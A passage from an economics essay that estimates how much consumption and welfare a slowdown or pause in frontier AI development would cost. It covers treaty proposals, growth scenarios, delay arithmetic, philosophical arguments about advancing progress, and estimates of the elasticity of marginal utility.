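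Critics who fear extinction think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, and thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small.

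*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan for a long halt. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, contains a draft treaty that could last for decades. Governments would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need government approval. People could keep using existing AI, and the treaty would make exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

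Even so, the treaty would prevent more than stronger models. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year, and the treaty would restrict the research behind this, so businesses would probably lose some cheaper versions of today's AI. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would also have to keep them in a monitored facility, which could be a nuisance for a drug company or a university.

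A halt that starts late might restrict existing AI too. Scher and colleagues wrote that once someone has trained an AI that can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already the main cause of faster progress. So a halt that began now might have to limit some of the most productive models in use. If so, it would lose more growth than a frontier slowdown as defined here.

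### Why most of the gains might survive

Most people make little use of the AI they already have. Barclays research described in Pound Sterling Live's *Companies Still Don't Know Where Their Potential AI Gains Lie* found that 45 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI for work by mid-2026, but just under 14 percent did so every day. Sparks, Meyer and colleagues surveyed executives at typical American firms and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives thought they had made.

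Past technologies took a long time to raise productivity. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis described by Fortune (2026), the personal computer slightly reduced productivity growth for four years, brought statistically significant gains only after eight, and had its greatest effect, about 0.6 percentage points a year, in year 12. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the PC's in 1981, AI's effect would peak around 2034. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

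The best-known estimate of what existing models could add is fairly large. In November 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by about 80 percent. Scaled up to the whole economy, this implied that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. Allowing for the tasks that Claude gets wrong reduces the figure to about 1.0, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*.

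I'm cautious about even the lower figure, because Claude estimated its own usefulness, and people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. But AI companies have released much stronger models since then, and a slowdown starting now would leave those in use. If existing AI can add 1 to 2 percentage points to baseline growth of 2 percent, it would add more than Cowen expects from AI altogether.

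Competition would also keep spreading today's abilities. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some trailing companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would let these companies close the gap. Customers would then have more suppliers, which would help growth, but the slowdown would be less effective.

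Narrow systems would also add some growth. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, many of which would otherwise have taken months of laboratory work to find. A treaty with exceptions for narrow AI could allow more work like this. But knowing a protein's shape helps early in drug development, and later stages such as clinical trials are weak links that limit the effect on growth.

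### Why most of the gains might be lost

Matthew Barnett argues the opposite in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Advocates of a pause often say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the only exception. Barnett replies that this exception will eventually cover almost everything, because in simple growth models AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth by a factor of ten or more.

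The comparison with electricity depends on how far along AI is. In 1880 Thomas Edison had only recently demonstrated his light bulb, and factories still ran on steam and water. Freezing electrical technology then would have lost nearly all its later benefits, while a freeze a few decades later would have lost much less. Factories gained only a little when they first swapped steam engines for electric motors, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly. The big gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their floor plans, which they could have done with motors that already existed. For office work, AI in late 2026 seems well past the stage electricity had reached in 1880, but it may not be for plumbing or nursing.

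The limits of what existing AI can do may matter more than how little people use it. Barnett and Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating labour across a broad range of ordinary jobs, rather than from speeding up research. That probably requires more general AI than today's. An assistant that drafts an accountant's letters saves some of the accountant's time, while an AI that can do the whole job lets a firm add accountants as fast as it can buy chips. The 10 percent growth in the previous section's models comes from the move from the first kind of AI to the second, which a frontier slowdown would delay.

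The history of the tractor supports this view as well as the view that adoption is slow. Tractors spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took another two decades to reach the Corn Belt, according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026). The early machines suited only a narrow range of work, and the economist Daniel Gross found that tractors spread widely once manufacturers had made them versatile enough. If engineers had stopped improving tractors in 1920, Corn Belt farmers might have kept using horses no matter how long they had to adapt.

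General AI is also hard to separate from narrow AI, because both use the same chips and many of the same methods. AlphaFold 2, for example, relied on attention, a technique developed for translating text. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, training runs that need approval could use only approved methods, so a team with a new idea for predicting how proteins behave might have to wait for permission or drop it.

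A slowdown would also reduce investment, because companies build many of their data centres to train the next generation of models. But some of the chips they already own could serve customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that, according to one frontier company's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs came from uses other than serving paying customers. If even part of that capacity can switch to serving customers, existing AI would become cheaper while measured investment fell, and the slowdown would reduce people's consumption less than it reduced GDP.

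### The dispute over robots

One commenter on Barnett's essay expected growth above 5 percent a year with AI held at its 2027 level, thinking of uses such as robotics. The commenter argued that existing models have enough general intelligence to run robots that replace a fair amount of manual labour. The remaining work, in the commenter's view, is ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027.

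Barnett was confident that this wouldn't happen by 2030 with or without a pause. Barnett also argued that most advocates of a pause want to limit the supply of chips to AI companies, which would raise the price of training robots. The effect on robots would be smaller than on chatbots, because robotics is limited more by a shortage of data than of chips. But developers generate some of that data in simulations, which need chips too.

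This objection is strong against a plan that makes chips scarce. It is weaker against a waiting period like Amodei's, which leaves the supply of chips alone, or a treaty that lets factories keep buying chips and monitors how they use them. The 5 percent forecast is still very optimistic. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress.

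The commenter also argued that a pause or slowdown could speed up the use of existing AI. While general AI is improving quickly, a robot maker has reason to wait a year or two before committing to a design, because the next model may make it obsolete. The same goes for a bank deciding whether to rebuild its software around today's AI. If the models stopped changing, companies would have less reason to wait.

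### When slow adoption prevents the loss

A year's delay at the frontier could matter a lot even if businesses take years to adopt AI. Suppose each new model raises output five years after its release, regardless of what else is happening. A model released a year late then raises output a year late, and the economy loses as much as it would have with instant adoption. The loss comes five years later, when few people will connect it to the slowdown.

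Slow adoption prevents the loss only if businesses have a backlog of AI capabilities they haven't yet put to use. An insurer that is still working out how to use the models of 2025, and won't be ready for anything better until 2030, loses nothing if the next model comes out in 2028 instead of 2027. The low rate of daily use suggests that many companies are in this position. But a more capable model might shorten the backlog by needing less preparation. If an AI could learn a job from the manuals and emails a new employee would get, the insurer wouldn't have to rebuild its systems before using it.

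So the backlog argument works best for short delays and for models only somewhat better than today's. It works badly for a halt lasting decades, because businesses would eventually run out of new uses for the old models.

### The share of extra growth lost

Suppose growth would be 2 percent a year without AI, 4 percent with existing AI and 10 percent with frontier AI. AI then adds 8 percentage points, 2 of them from existing AI. A slowdown that holds growth at 4 percent for a year loses the other 6, or 75 percent of the growth from AI.

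Over five years, compounding slightly raises the share of AI's gains that a slowdown would lose. Someone who starts with yearly consumption of $40,000 would reach about $64,400 with frontier AI, $48,700 with existing AI and $44,200 with no AI. AI would add about $20,300 to that person's yearly consumption, and the slowdown would lose about $15,800 of that, or 78 percent.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

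| Growth with existing AI | Growth with frontier AI | Share of extra growth lost in a one-year slowdown | Share of extra consumption lost by the end of a five-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 88% | 89% |
| 4% | 10% | 75% | 78% |
| 5% | 10% | 63% | 66% |
| 4% | 5% | 33% | 35% |

The 3 percent in the top row is roughly what Anthropic's estimate implies after the allowance for errors, and the 5 percent in the third row is the commenter's forecast. If frontier AI would bring 10 percent growth, a full halt loses most of the gains even under the commenter's optimistic forecast for existing AI. In the bottom row, frontier AI adds only one percentage point of growth to what existing AI provides, so the slowdown loses about a third of a much smaller gain. After five years, people are about 5 percent poorer than they would have been, compared with 24 percent in the second row.

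These sums make two unlikely assumptions, that the slowdown stops all frontier progress and that frontier AI would have brought its full growth rate from the first day. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay broad automation by 3.5 to 5 months. If growth during the delay were 4 percent a year instead of 10 percent, people would be about 2 percent poorer afterwards, compared with 5.5 percent for a full year's halt. And if frontier AI would not have brought 10 percent growth until 2035, a slowdown in 2027 would lose none of that growth that year.

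Another assumption, that existing AI would keep adding 2 points to growth, understates how much growth a long halt would lose. At some point businesses will have found most of existing AI's uses. Growth would then drift back towards 2 percent, while continued frontier development might have kept it high. The share of AI's extra growth that is lost therefore rises with the length of the halt, and would approach 100 percent under a permanent ban.

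### Measurements that would narrow the range

Charlie Guthmann's *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (2026) poses the question in a testable form. In its scenario, everyone can download the best current models, and each team can use perhaps a hundredth of the original training computation per year to adapt them. People can also keep improving the software around the models, reorganizing their companies and running data centres more efficiently. Guthmann asks how much lower growth in GDP and in AI's capabilities would be after one year, or five, and had not seen a great analysis of this. Anthropic's growth scenarios, published the same month, don't answer the question because they leave out the possibility of a pause, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out.

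A researcher could run part of Guthmann's test by giving two groups of similar companies the same model. One group would keep it for two years while the other got every upgrade, and both could freely adapt their software and working methods. If productivity rose almost as fast in the group with the old model, most of the near-term gains would survive a slowdown. AI companies may already have rough evidence in their records of customers who stayed with an old model after a better one came out. The extra price customers pay for the newest model would also be evidence, although it leaves out any benefit they don't have to pay for.

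Companies may not use AI for a task because the model fails at it, because they haven't connected the model to their systems, or because a regulator forbids it. A frontier slowdown prolongs only the failures that better models would fix. A survey that sorted tasks by these reasons, and weighted each task by the wages companies now pay for it, would give a direct estimate of how much growth depends on better AI.

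None of this would reveal much about an AI that can replace a worker entirely, just as a study of Wheat Belt farms in 1920 would have measured the value of the existing tractor and missed the value of the later general-purpose one. To learn about that kind of AI, it may be most useful to track how many whole jobs, rather than separate tasks, AI does without help. Barnett is probably right that most of the growth depends on the frontier if that number jumps each time a stronger model comes out and barely moves in between, but the commenter has the better case if it keeps climbing between releases.

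## Turn a delay into lost consumption

A five-year slowdown that holds annual growth at 4 percent instead of 10 leaves people about 24 percent poorer when it ends than they would otherwise have been. Whether that percentage gap then widens, stays the same or closes matters more than its initial size. Lost growth compounds for generations in the full sense only if the gap keeps widening.

### Slower growth and later growth

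Suppose a policy permanently lowers growth from 2 percent to 1 percent a year. If growth compounds continuously, consumption that grows at a rate *g* for *t* years rises by a factor of e^(*gt*). After 100 years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^1, or about 2.7, at the slower rate and e^2, or about 7.4, at the faster one. Consumption is therefore 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent, lower than it would have been without the policy. After 200 years it is 86 percent lower, and the gap keeps widening.

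Suppose that frontier AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent today, and a policy postpones this by five years. Without the delay, consumption after *t* years is today's level times e^(0.10*t*). With it, consumption grows at 2 percent for five years and at 10 percent from then on, so it is today's level times e^(0.02 × 5) × e^(0.10(*t* − 5)). The ratio of the delayed path to the other is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, so consumption is 33 percent lower at every date after the delay ends. (Compounding once a year, as in the earlier examples, makes it 31 percent.) If existing AI keeps growth at 4 percent during the delay, the loss is 26 percent.

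In dollars, this gap does keep growing. Someone who starts with $40,000 a year has $198,000 after 20 years instead of $296,000, and $1.46 million after 40 years instead of $2.18 million. But that person reaches every level of consumption at most four years late, because five years of growth at 2 percent raise consumption as much as one year at 10 percent.

The gap in consumption depends on the percentage points of growth lost each year, multiplied by the number of years. Losing 8 points for five years and losing 1 point for 40 years both come to 40, so both leave people 33 percent poorer. The total stays at 40 after the five-year delay ends, but it keeps rising past year 40 if growth is permanently 1 point lower.

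| How much lower consumption is after: | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is 1 point lower for good | 10% | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 10 percent growth starts five years late and continues | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 percent growth starts five years late and stops once AI has raised output 3.6-fold | 33% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 percent growth never starts | 55% | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |

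The third row uses the 3.6-fold rise from Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, in which people keep 5 percent of tasks. It assumes that AI adds 8 points a year to growth until it has produced that rise, after which growth returns to 2 percent. This takes 16 years without the delay and 21 years with it. After year 21, people are as rich as they would have been without the delay. The growth argument is therefore weaker in this model for two reasons, because weak links limit how much AI can add and let a delayed economy catch up.

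Growth could also be faster after a slowdown than it would have been otherwise, for instance because chips kept getting cheaper in the meantime. Twenty years of growth at 12 percent instead of 10 would make up the whole 33 percent, but it would be rash to count on that.

The losses from a pause can also keep growing after it ends. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an investor's model from May 2026, examines a two-year pause starting in 2028. In its central case, AI companies earn half as much in 2029 as they would have without the pause, and 87 percent less in 2040. The gap widens because the model assumes that regulation will hold AI progress to half its unrestricted pace after the pause. Extending the pause from two years to four only slightly increases the immediate fall in American share prices, from 27.8 to 29.6 percent. The fall varies more with the strictness of the later regulation,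 from 24.5 percent under weak rules to 30.3 percent under strict ones.

These are revenues and share prices, not measures of consumption. One commenter pointed out that investors who leave AI will put their money into something else. The model also assumes that growth would otherwise reach 30 percent by 2040. Still, the model shows how a temporary pause can become a permanent loss of growth. Anyone who defends a slowdown as only a delay has to explain how the slowdown would end.

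### How a tenth of a point becomes a trillion dollars

Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate, which Krier started from, is for one year of American growth at 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent. The extra tenth of a point raises output by about $90 a person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million Americans. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Over 25 years, an extra $30.6 billion a year adds up to $765 billion.

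Clancy then adds the value of better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. Growth of 2.1 percent is 5 percent faster than growth of 2 percent, so Clancy assumes that life expectancy also rises 5 percent faster that year, which gives each person an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the bottom of that range, the 1.8 days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in all. Income and health together come to about $1.2 trillion.

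Clancy acknowledges that the calculation ignores people not yet born and changes in population, holds the $90 constant even though it would grow with the economy, and doesn't discount later benefits. It also counts output, and counting consumption instead would reduce the income part to $340 billion.

Coefficient Giving's online calculator, *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), is a fuller version that follows the economy for 300 years with and without the boost. Clancy's explainer of the same name describes the method. For each year, the calculator works out how much cash would leave people as well off as the extra progress would, then how large a fund would be needed today to pay out that cash at a market interest rate. It accounts for longer lives and later generations. With the default settings it also gives $1.2 trillion, so the shortcuts in the simple version roughly cancel out. Users can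 choose a brief or lasting boost and change the interest rate, the value of a year of life and the growth rate.

Clancy's dollar figure does not scale up well to AI. If AI would add 8 points to growth, simple scaling puts the loss from a year without it at 80 times that from Clancy's tenth of a point, or about $61 trillion in income alone, which is two years of American output. The gap would last in AI's case too, but while someone who is 0.1 percent richer values another dollar about as much as before, someone whose income has risen 28-fold values it much less. Clancy's figures also assume broadly shared progress, whereas much of the income from AI might go to the people who own the chips. And AI that took over office work would not necessarily lengthen lives at the same pace.

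Clancy's trillion-dollar figure assumes that progress brings no new danger. In an earlier paper, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) considers pausing all science for a year, given that science may soon allow small groups to engineer deadly viruses. The pause would postpone that dangerous period by a year, but it would also postpone the benefits of science.

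In the simplest version, a parent cares equally about a child and a grandchild. A year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit, gaining about 0.125 percent in lifetime welfare from higher income and another 0.26 percent from better health. Since the danger threatens both lives but only the grandchild gains, the year of science is worth having if the extra danger kills fewer than about 0.2 percent of people a year. Clancy's preferred model puts the threshold at 0.12 percent. Clancy relies on forecasts from a long tournament among experts and skilled forecasters, which imply that the extra danger would kill between 0.002 and 0.04 percent of people a year, well below either threshold.

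The case against a pause may fail if the viruses could also end civilization. With the biosecurity experts' forecasts, one version of the model favours a pause if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. The skilled forecasters put the extinction risk 140 times lower, so the future would have to be worth far more to justify a pause. These estimates don't apply to AI, which the paper leaves out of the dangers it considers. But slowing AI involves the same tradeoff if a delay postpones both the benefits and the danger.

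### When the end also comes later

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord considers this structure in its purest form. He imagines a burst of progress that puts all of civilization, from its technology to its moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. Whether this is good depends on how humanity will end.

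If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, the burst skips a year at today's quality of life and adds a year at the final quality, which could be far higher. But progress might cause the end, perhaps through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after someone invents it. The burst then brings the end a year closer too, so humanity reaches each stage sooner but loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing to replace it. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

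If the date of humanity's end is fixed, a year's delay means humanity loses a year of life at its best. If the end also comes a year later, the delay adds a year of life as it is now and takes nothing away. People are still poorer at each date than they would have been without the delay, until the final year, when they would otherwise have been dead.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of life at the end of history will be 10 times as good as a year now. Advancing progress by a year then gains 9 units if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it moves, so the advance is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed end is more than 10 percent. The argument therefore doesn't condemn progress, and Ord stresses that it isn't meant to. It challenges the assumption that the historical benefits of progress are enough to show that advancing it is good. Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because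 their models usually run forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. Discounting future welfare also hides the problem, because it makes the lost years at the end count for almost nothing.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that fixed-end futures probably contain most of the value, because a civilization that destroys itself has probably ended early, governed itself badly and never spread far beyond Earth. Even if both kinds of future are equally likely, it argues, we should bet on the kind with more to gain. This is partly right, but the length of a future doesn't matter here. With a fixed end, a one-year advance swaps a year like now for a year like the final one, so what matters is how good the final year is. The essay also admits that its conclusion could reverse if self-inflicted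 endings are much more likely. If they are 15 times as likely as fixed ones, the final year would have to be more than 16 times as good as a year now. The essay also makes an exception for technologies with a clear way of increasing the risk of extinction, and people dispute whether frontier AI is one of them.

Ord's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a frontier slowdown, which holds back one technology while the rest of civilization keeps advancing. Ord calls this *differential progress* and is open to it. Slowing AI alone is better than slowing everything if AI is the main danger and most good things come from elsewhere, but worse if people need advanced AI to protect them from other dangers. Also, progress is certain to bring about the ending in Ord's example, whereas a catastrophe from AI may never happen, and a slowdown might change its probability as well as its date.

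### Growth can't continue forever

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts for a different reason that a delay would make the distant future much worse. He argues that material progress must stop long before human history does. People in the far future will live in a "saturated" world, where progress is almost finished, and they will be about equally well off whether the world reached that point early or late. If the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. Christiano accepts that growth should probably dominate our thinking if we care only about the next 100 years, or perhaps even 500.

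The claim that growth must stop rests on physical limits. The economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued in *Limits to growth* that present growth rates could not last another ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so in ten thousand years it would grow by a factor of 10^200. There are only about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Holden Karnofsky made the same point with different growth rates in *This Can't Go On*. After 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth, the economy would need to produce more than today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. At 10 percent, it would reach that point in about 1,700 years.

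Many readers replied that growth doesn't have to use more material, since people can make better things out of the same atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answers that a single experience could in principle be valuable enough to sustain such growth, but someone would have to value it about 10^71 times as highly as everything the world now produces in a year. He thinks a civilization able to create such experiences would be more likely to quickly approach the best possible arrangement of matter than to improve by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. He concedes that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible.

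Commenters on *This Can't Go On* raised better objections. One found the comparison between money and atoms obscure, because Jeff Bezos, with 78 organs and $200 billion, was worth roughly $3 billion per organ, and nobody knows at what figure per organ a fortune becomes implausible. Another proposed information as the real limit and calculated that 2 percent growth would use up the galaxy's capacity for it in 12,395 years. A third quoted Ord's 2009 reply to Hanson that even if a region of space can be in only finitely many states, nobody knows how valuable the best of them is. These objections make the date of the limit very uncertain, but they give little reason to expect steady exponential growth for tens of thousands of years.

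If growth does stop, a delay has no effect on living standards for most of a long future. Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If living standards reach their ceiling within 10,000 years, then for more than 99.99 percent of that time people will be exactly as well off as they would have been without the delay.

But physical limits are too distant to matter for a government's decisions about the next century. A 33 percent loss that lasts for 1,700 years would affect dozens of generations. Economic limits, such as the tasks AI can't do, could start to constrain growth after 20 years and could close the gap within a lifetime.

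## Decide how fast extra consumption loses value

Losing a third of their consumption would be a hardship for someone on $40,000 a year, but much less of one for someone on $2 million. How much less depends on γ, the elasticity of marginal utility. Economists have estimated γ in at least half a dozen ways, and most of the estimates relevant to slowing AI lie between 1 and 2. If γ is 1, the loss from a delay never shrinks, but if γ is 2, it has almost vanished after 40 years.

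### The utility function

Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consumption *c*:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

At γ = 1 the fraction would divide by zero, so the formula becomes u(c) = ū + log c, where log is the natural logarithm. Here c = 1 stands for today's average American consumption, about $40,000, so c = 10 means $400,000. One unit of utility is then the good that $40,000 would do if every dollar of it helped as much as one extra dollar helps the average American today.

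The constant ū (u-bar) sets the value of being alive. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so a life worth living must have a utility above zero. When γ is above 1, the fraction alone is negative, so ū must be large enough to make the total positive. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life at today's American standard is worth six years' consumption, or 6 units. That makes ū equal to 6 at γ = 1 and 7 at γ = 2. The constant cancels out when we compare two standards of living, so it matters only when one of the alternatives is death.

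The table shows how much utility a person gains when their consumption doubles.

| γ | From $40,000 to $80,000 | From $400,000 to $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

γ makes only a modest difference to the value of the first doubling of consumption. For someone already ten times as rich, a doubling is worth about 50 times as much at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 2.

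Each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the one before. At γ = 2 that is half as much, so the gains run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1. Infinite consumption would therefore raise an average American's utility from 6 to 7. For any γ above 1, the maximum gain from today's level is 1/(γ − 1) units, which is 2 units at γ = 1.5 and 4 at γ = 1.25. At γ = 1 every doubling adds the same 0.69 units, so utility has no ceiling, and below 1 each doubling adds more than the last.

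For consumption gains that people might actually see, how far γ is above 1 matters much more than whether it is above 1. Crossing that threshold makes a sharp difference only when consumption grows without limit, because welfare then has a ceiling. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 100 units above the starting level, and a 50-fold rise in consumption adds 3.8 units, compared with 3.9 at γ = 1.

### How economists estimate γ

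One way to estimate γ is to look at what risks people will take with their income. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) analysed a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*. Interviewers asked respondents to choose between a job that guaranteed their current income for life and a job with equal chances of doubling it or cutting it by some fraction. Someone with γ = 1 would risk any cut smaller than a half, and someone with γ = 2 any cut smaller than a third. The answers implied an average γ of 6.6, at which a person would refuse to risk a cut of more than about 12 percent.

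But when the risky job offered a gain of only 20 percent, the same people's answers implied an average γ of 24.4. A constant γ can't produce both results. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* offers an explanation. Some spending, such as housing, is expensive to change, so a moderate loss of income has to come out of everything else, and people fear it more than its size would justify. Estimates based on risk also vary widely. According to *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* (2018), models of asset prices usually need a value of about 10 or more, while studies of individuals find values between 0.7 and 2.

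Economists can also estimate γ from working hours. If extra consumption lost its value quickly, people would respond to a pay rise by working much less, because they would soon have most of what they wanted. In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, Chetty (2006) derived γ from how people's work responds to extra income and to higher wages. Estimates from 33 studies averaged about 1, and Chetty showed that for γ to be above 2, higher wages would have to reduce work more sharply than any of those studies had found. One weakness of this method is that working changes what people need to buy, such as a second car, and this can look like a change in the value of money. Chetty used consumption data to limit that error. Another weakness is that many employees can't choose their hours.

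Economists can also estimate γ from how people save. When interest rates rise, people who don't mind uneven consumption put off spending to earn the interest. The strength of this response is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which in the standard formula equals 1/γ. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, draws on Havránek and colleagues' meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates. The American estimates average 0.594, which implies a γ of about 1.7. But households that can't borrow have little choice about when they spend, so their behaviour may reflect borrowing limits more than preferences. An average of published estimates also leaves out those that researchers chose not to publish.

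A more direct method is to ask people how happy they are. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used more than 200,000 responses to six surveys covering over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They estimated the γ that best fitted the relation between household income and reported happiness, allowing for age, education, marriage and employment. The six surveys gave estimates from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. These estimates assume that a step from 3 to 4 on the happiness scale means as much as a step from 7 to 8. After testing this assumption, they lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

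These estimates agree closely, but Layard and colleagues excluded the people whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances predicted. They also compared people within the same country and year, so their results don't show whether people become happier when a whole country gets richer, as it would in an AI boom. If people mostly care about having more than their neighbours, a general rise in income would do less good than these figures suggest.

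Taxes are evidence of what a society chooses collectively. Suppose a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. If γ is 1, everyone pays the same share of their income, and if it is above 1, the rich pay a larger share. γ then equals log(1 − marginal tax rate) divided by log(1 − average tax rate). For example, if someone pays 20 percent of their income in tax and 30 percent on the next pound they earn, γ is 1.6. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) estimates γ at about 1.5 from the British tax schedule. Pooling this with evidence from saving, insurance and demand for goods also gives about 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. But real tax schedules also reflect the need for revenue, political bargaining and the worry that high rates discourage work, and nobody can check whether equal sacrifice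 was the aim.

Finally, we can ask experts. In a 2018 survey by Drupp and colleagues, the average recommended value was 1.35 and the median was 1 (Freeman and Groom, 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*). In Freeman and Groom's own survey, the median was 1 among all respondents and 1.4 among the experts. These answers are partly based on the studies above. The experts were recommending values for ordinary public policy in economies that grow by 1 or 2 percent a year.

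### Official values

HM Treasury uses a γ of 1 to discount future benefits and 1.3 to compare people with different incomes in the same year. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom, whose independent review the Treasury commissioned, recommended 1.25 for both, with a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. The Treasury can accept or reject the recommendation. They chose a value below the pooled British estimate because part of that estimate comes from private saving and insurance, which they think are weaker guides to public policy. Freeman and Groom also advise a full analysis of welfare, rather than reliance on a standard discount rate, for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate, which would surely include advanced AI.

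The American equivalent is Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but the Trump administration revoked the revision in 2025 and restored the 2003 version. The discount rates in that version, 3 and 7 percent, come from market returns, so no one has to choose a γ.

### Risk, inequality and time

In the standard formula, γ measures how much people dislike risk, how much more a dollar helps the poor than the rich, and how much people mind having plenty in some years and little in others. A single value may not be right for all three.

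Kimball and colleagues asked the same people about risk, inequality and uneven consumption over time. For inequality, interviewers asked, for example, whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like the respondent's than $4,000 would to a similar family with twice the income. Someone who thinks the two gifts matter equally has a γ of 2. The average γ was between 2.3 and 3 for inequality and 6.6 for risk, while the median for uneven consumption over time was about 0.6. People who were more averse to risk tended to be somewhat more averse to inequality, but neither attitude was closely related to their attitude to time. The sample was small and the questions were hard, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gaps between them are large.

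*Epstein–Zin preferences*, which economists use widely in finance, treat risk and time separately. The calculation first uses a risk parameter to find the certain level of consumption that a person would consider as good as their uncertain future. It then uses a time parameter to combine that level with consumption today. Freeman and Groom describe a 2025 calibration by Emmerling and colleagues that sets the time parameter at 1.5 and the risk parameter at 7.3. With a risk parameter of 1.5, a gamble with equal chances of halving or doubling someone's consumption is as good as a certain 89 percent of what they have now. With 7.3, it is as good as 56 percent. Because the two parameters are separate, someone can be very averse to gambles and still put a high value on growth that is certain.

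Epstein–Zin preferences are hard to apply to extinction. If extinction counts as zero consumption and the risk parameter is above 1, the first step assigns zero value to any future with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Nobody makes choices that way, so a model has to treat death as only finitely bad, as ū does in Jones's formula.

People may also dislike catastrophes for reasons unrelated to consumption. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a random 10 percent of people, since each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think the first is worse, and that counting this could lead to more caution. Anyone who agrees should give extinction extra weight directly rather than raise γ to 6.6, which would also imply that guaranteed growth is worth almost nothing to people once they are comfortable.

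To value the growth lost to a slowdown, γ should measure how the worth of a given gain changes with people's standard of living, rather than their aversion to risk, because the people who lose are those who would have been richer later. The happiness surveys measure this most directly, followed by the tax schedules, and together they suggest a γ between 1.25 and 1.5. Chetty's result suggests a lower value, closer to 1, while the inequality questions in Kimball's survey suggest one above 2. The answers to those questions changed with the wording, however, because respondents favoured whichever family had an income like their own. It makes sense to use 1.25 to 1.5 and then check whether the conclusion holds at 1 and at 2.

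### Incomes that nobody has studied

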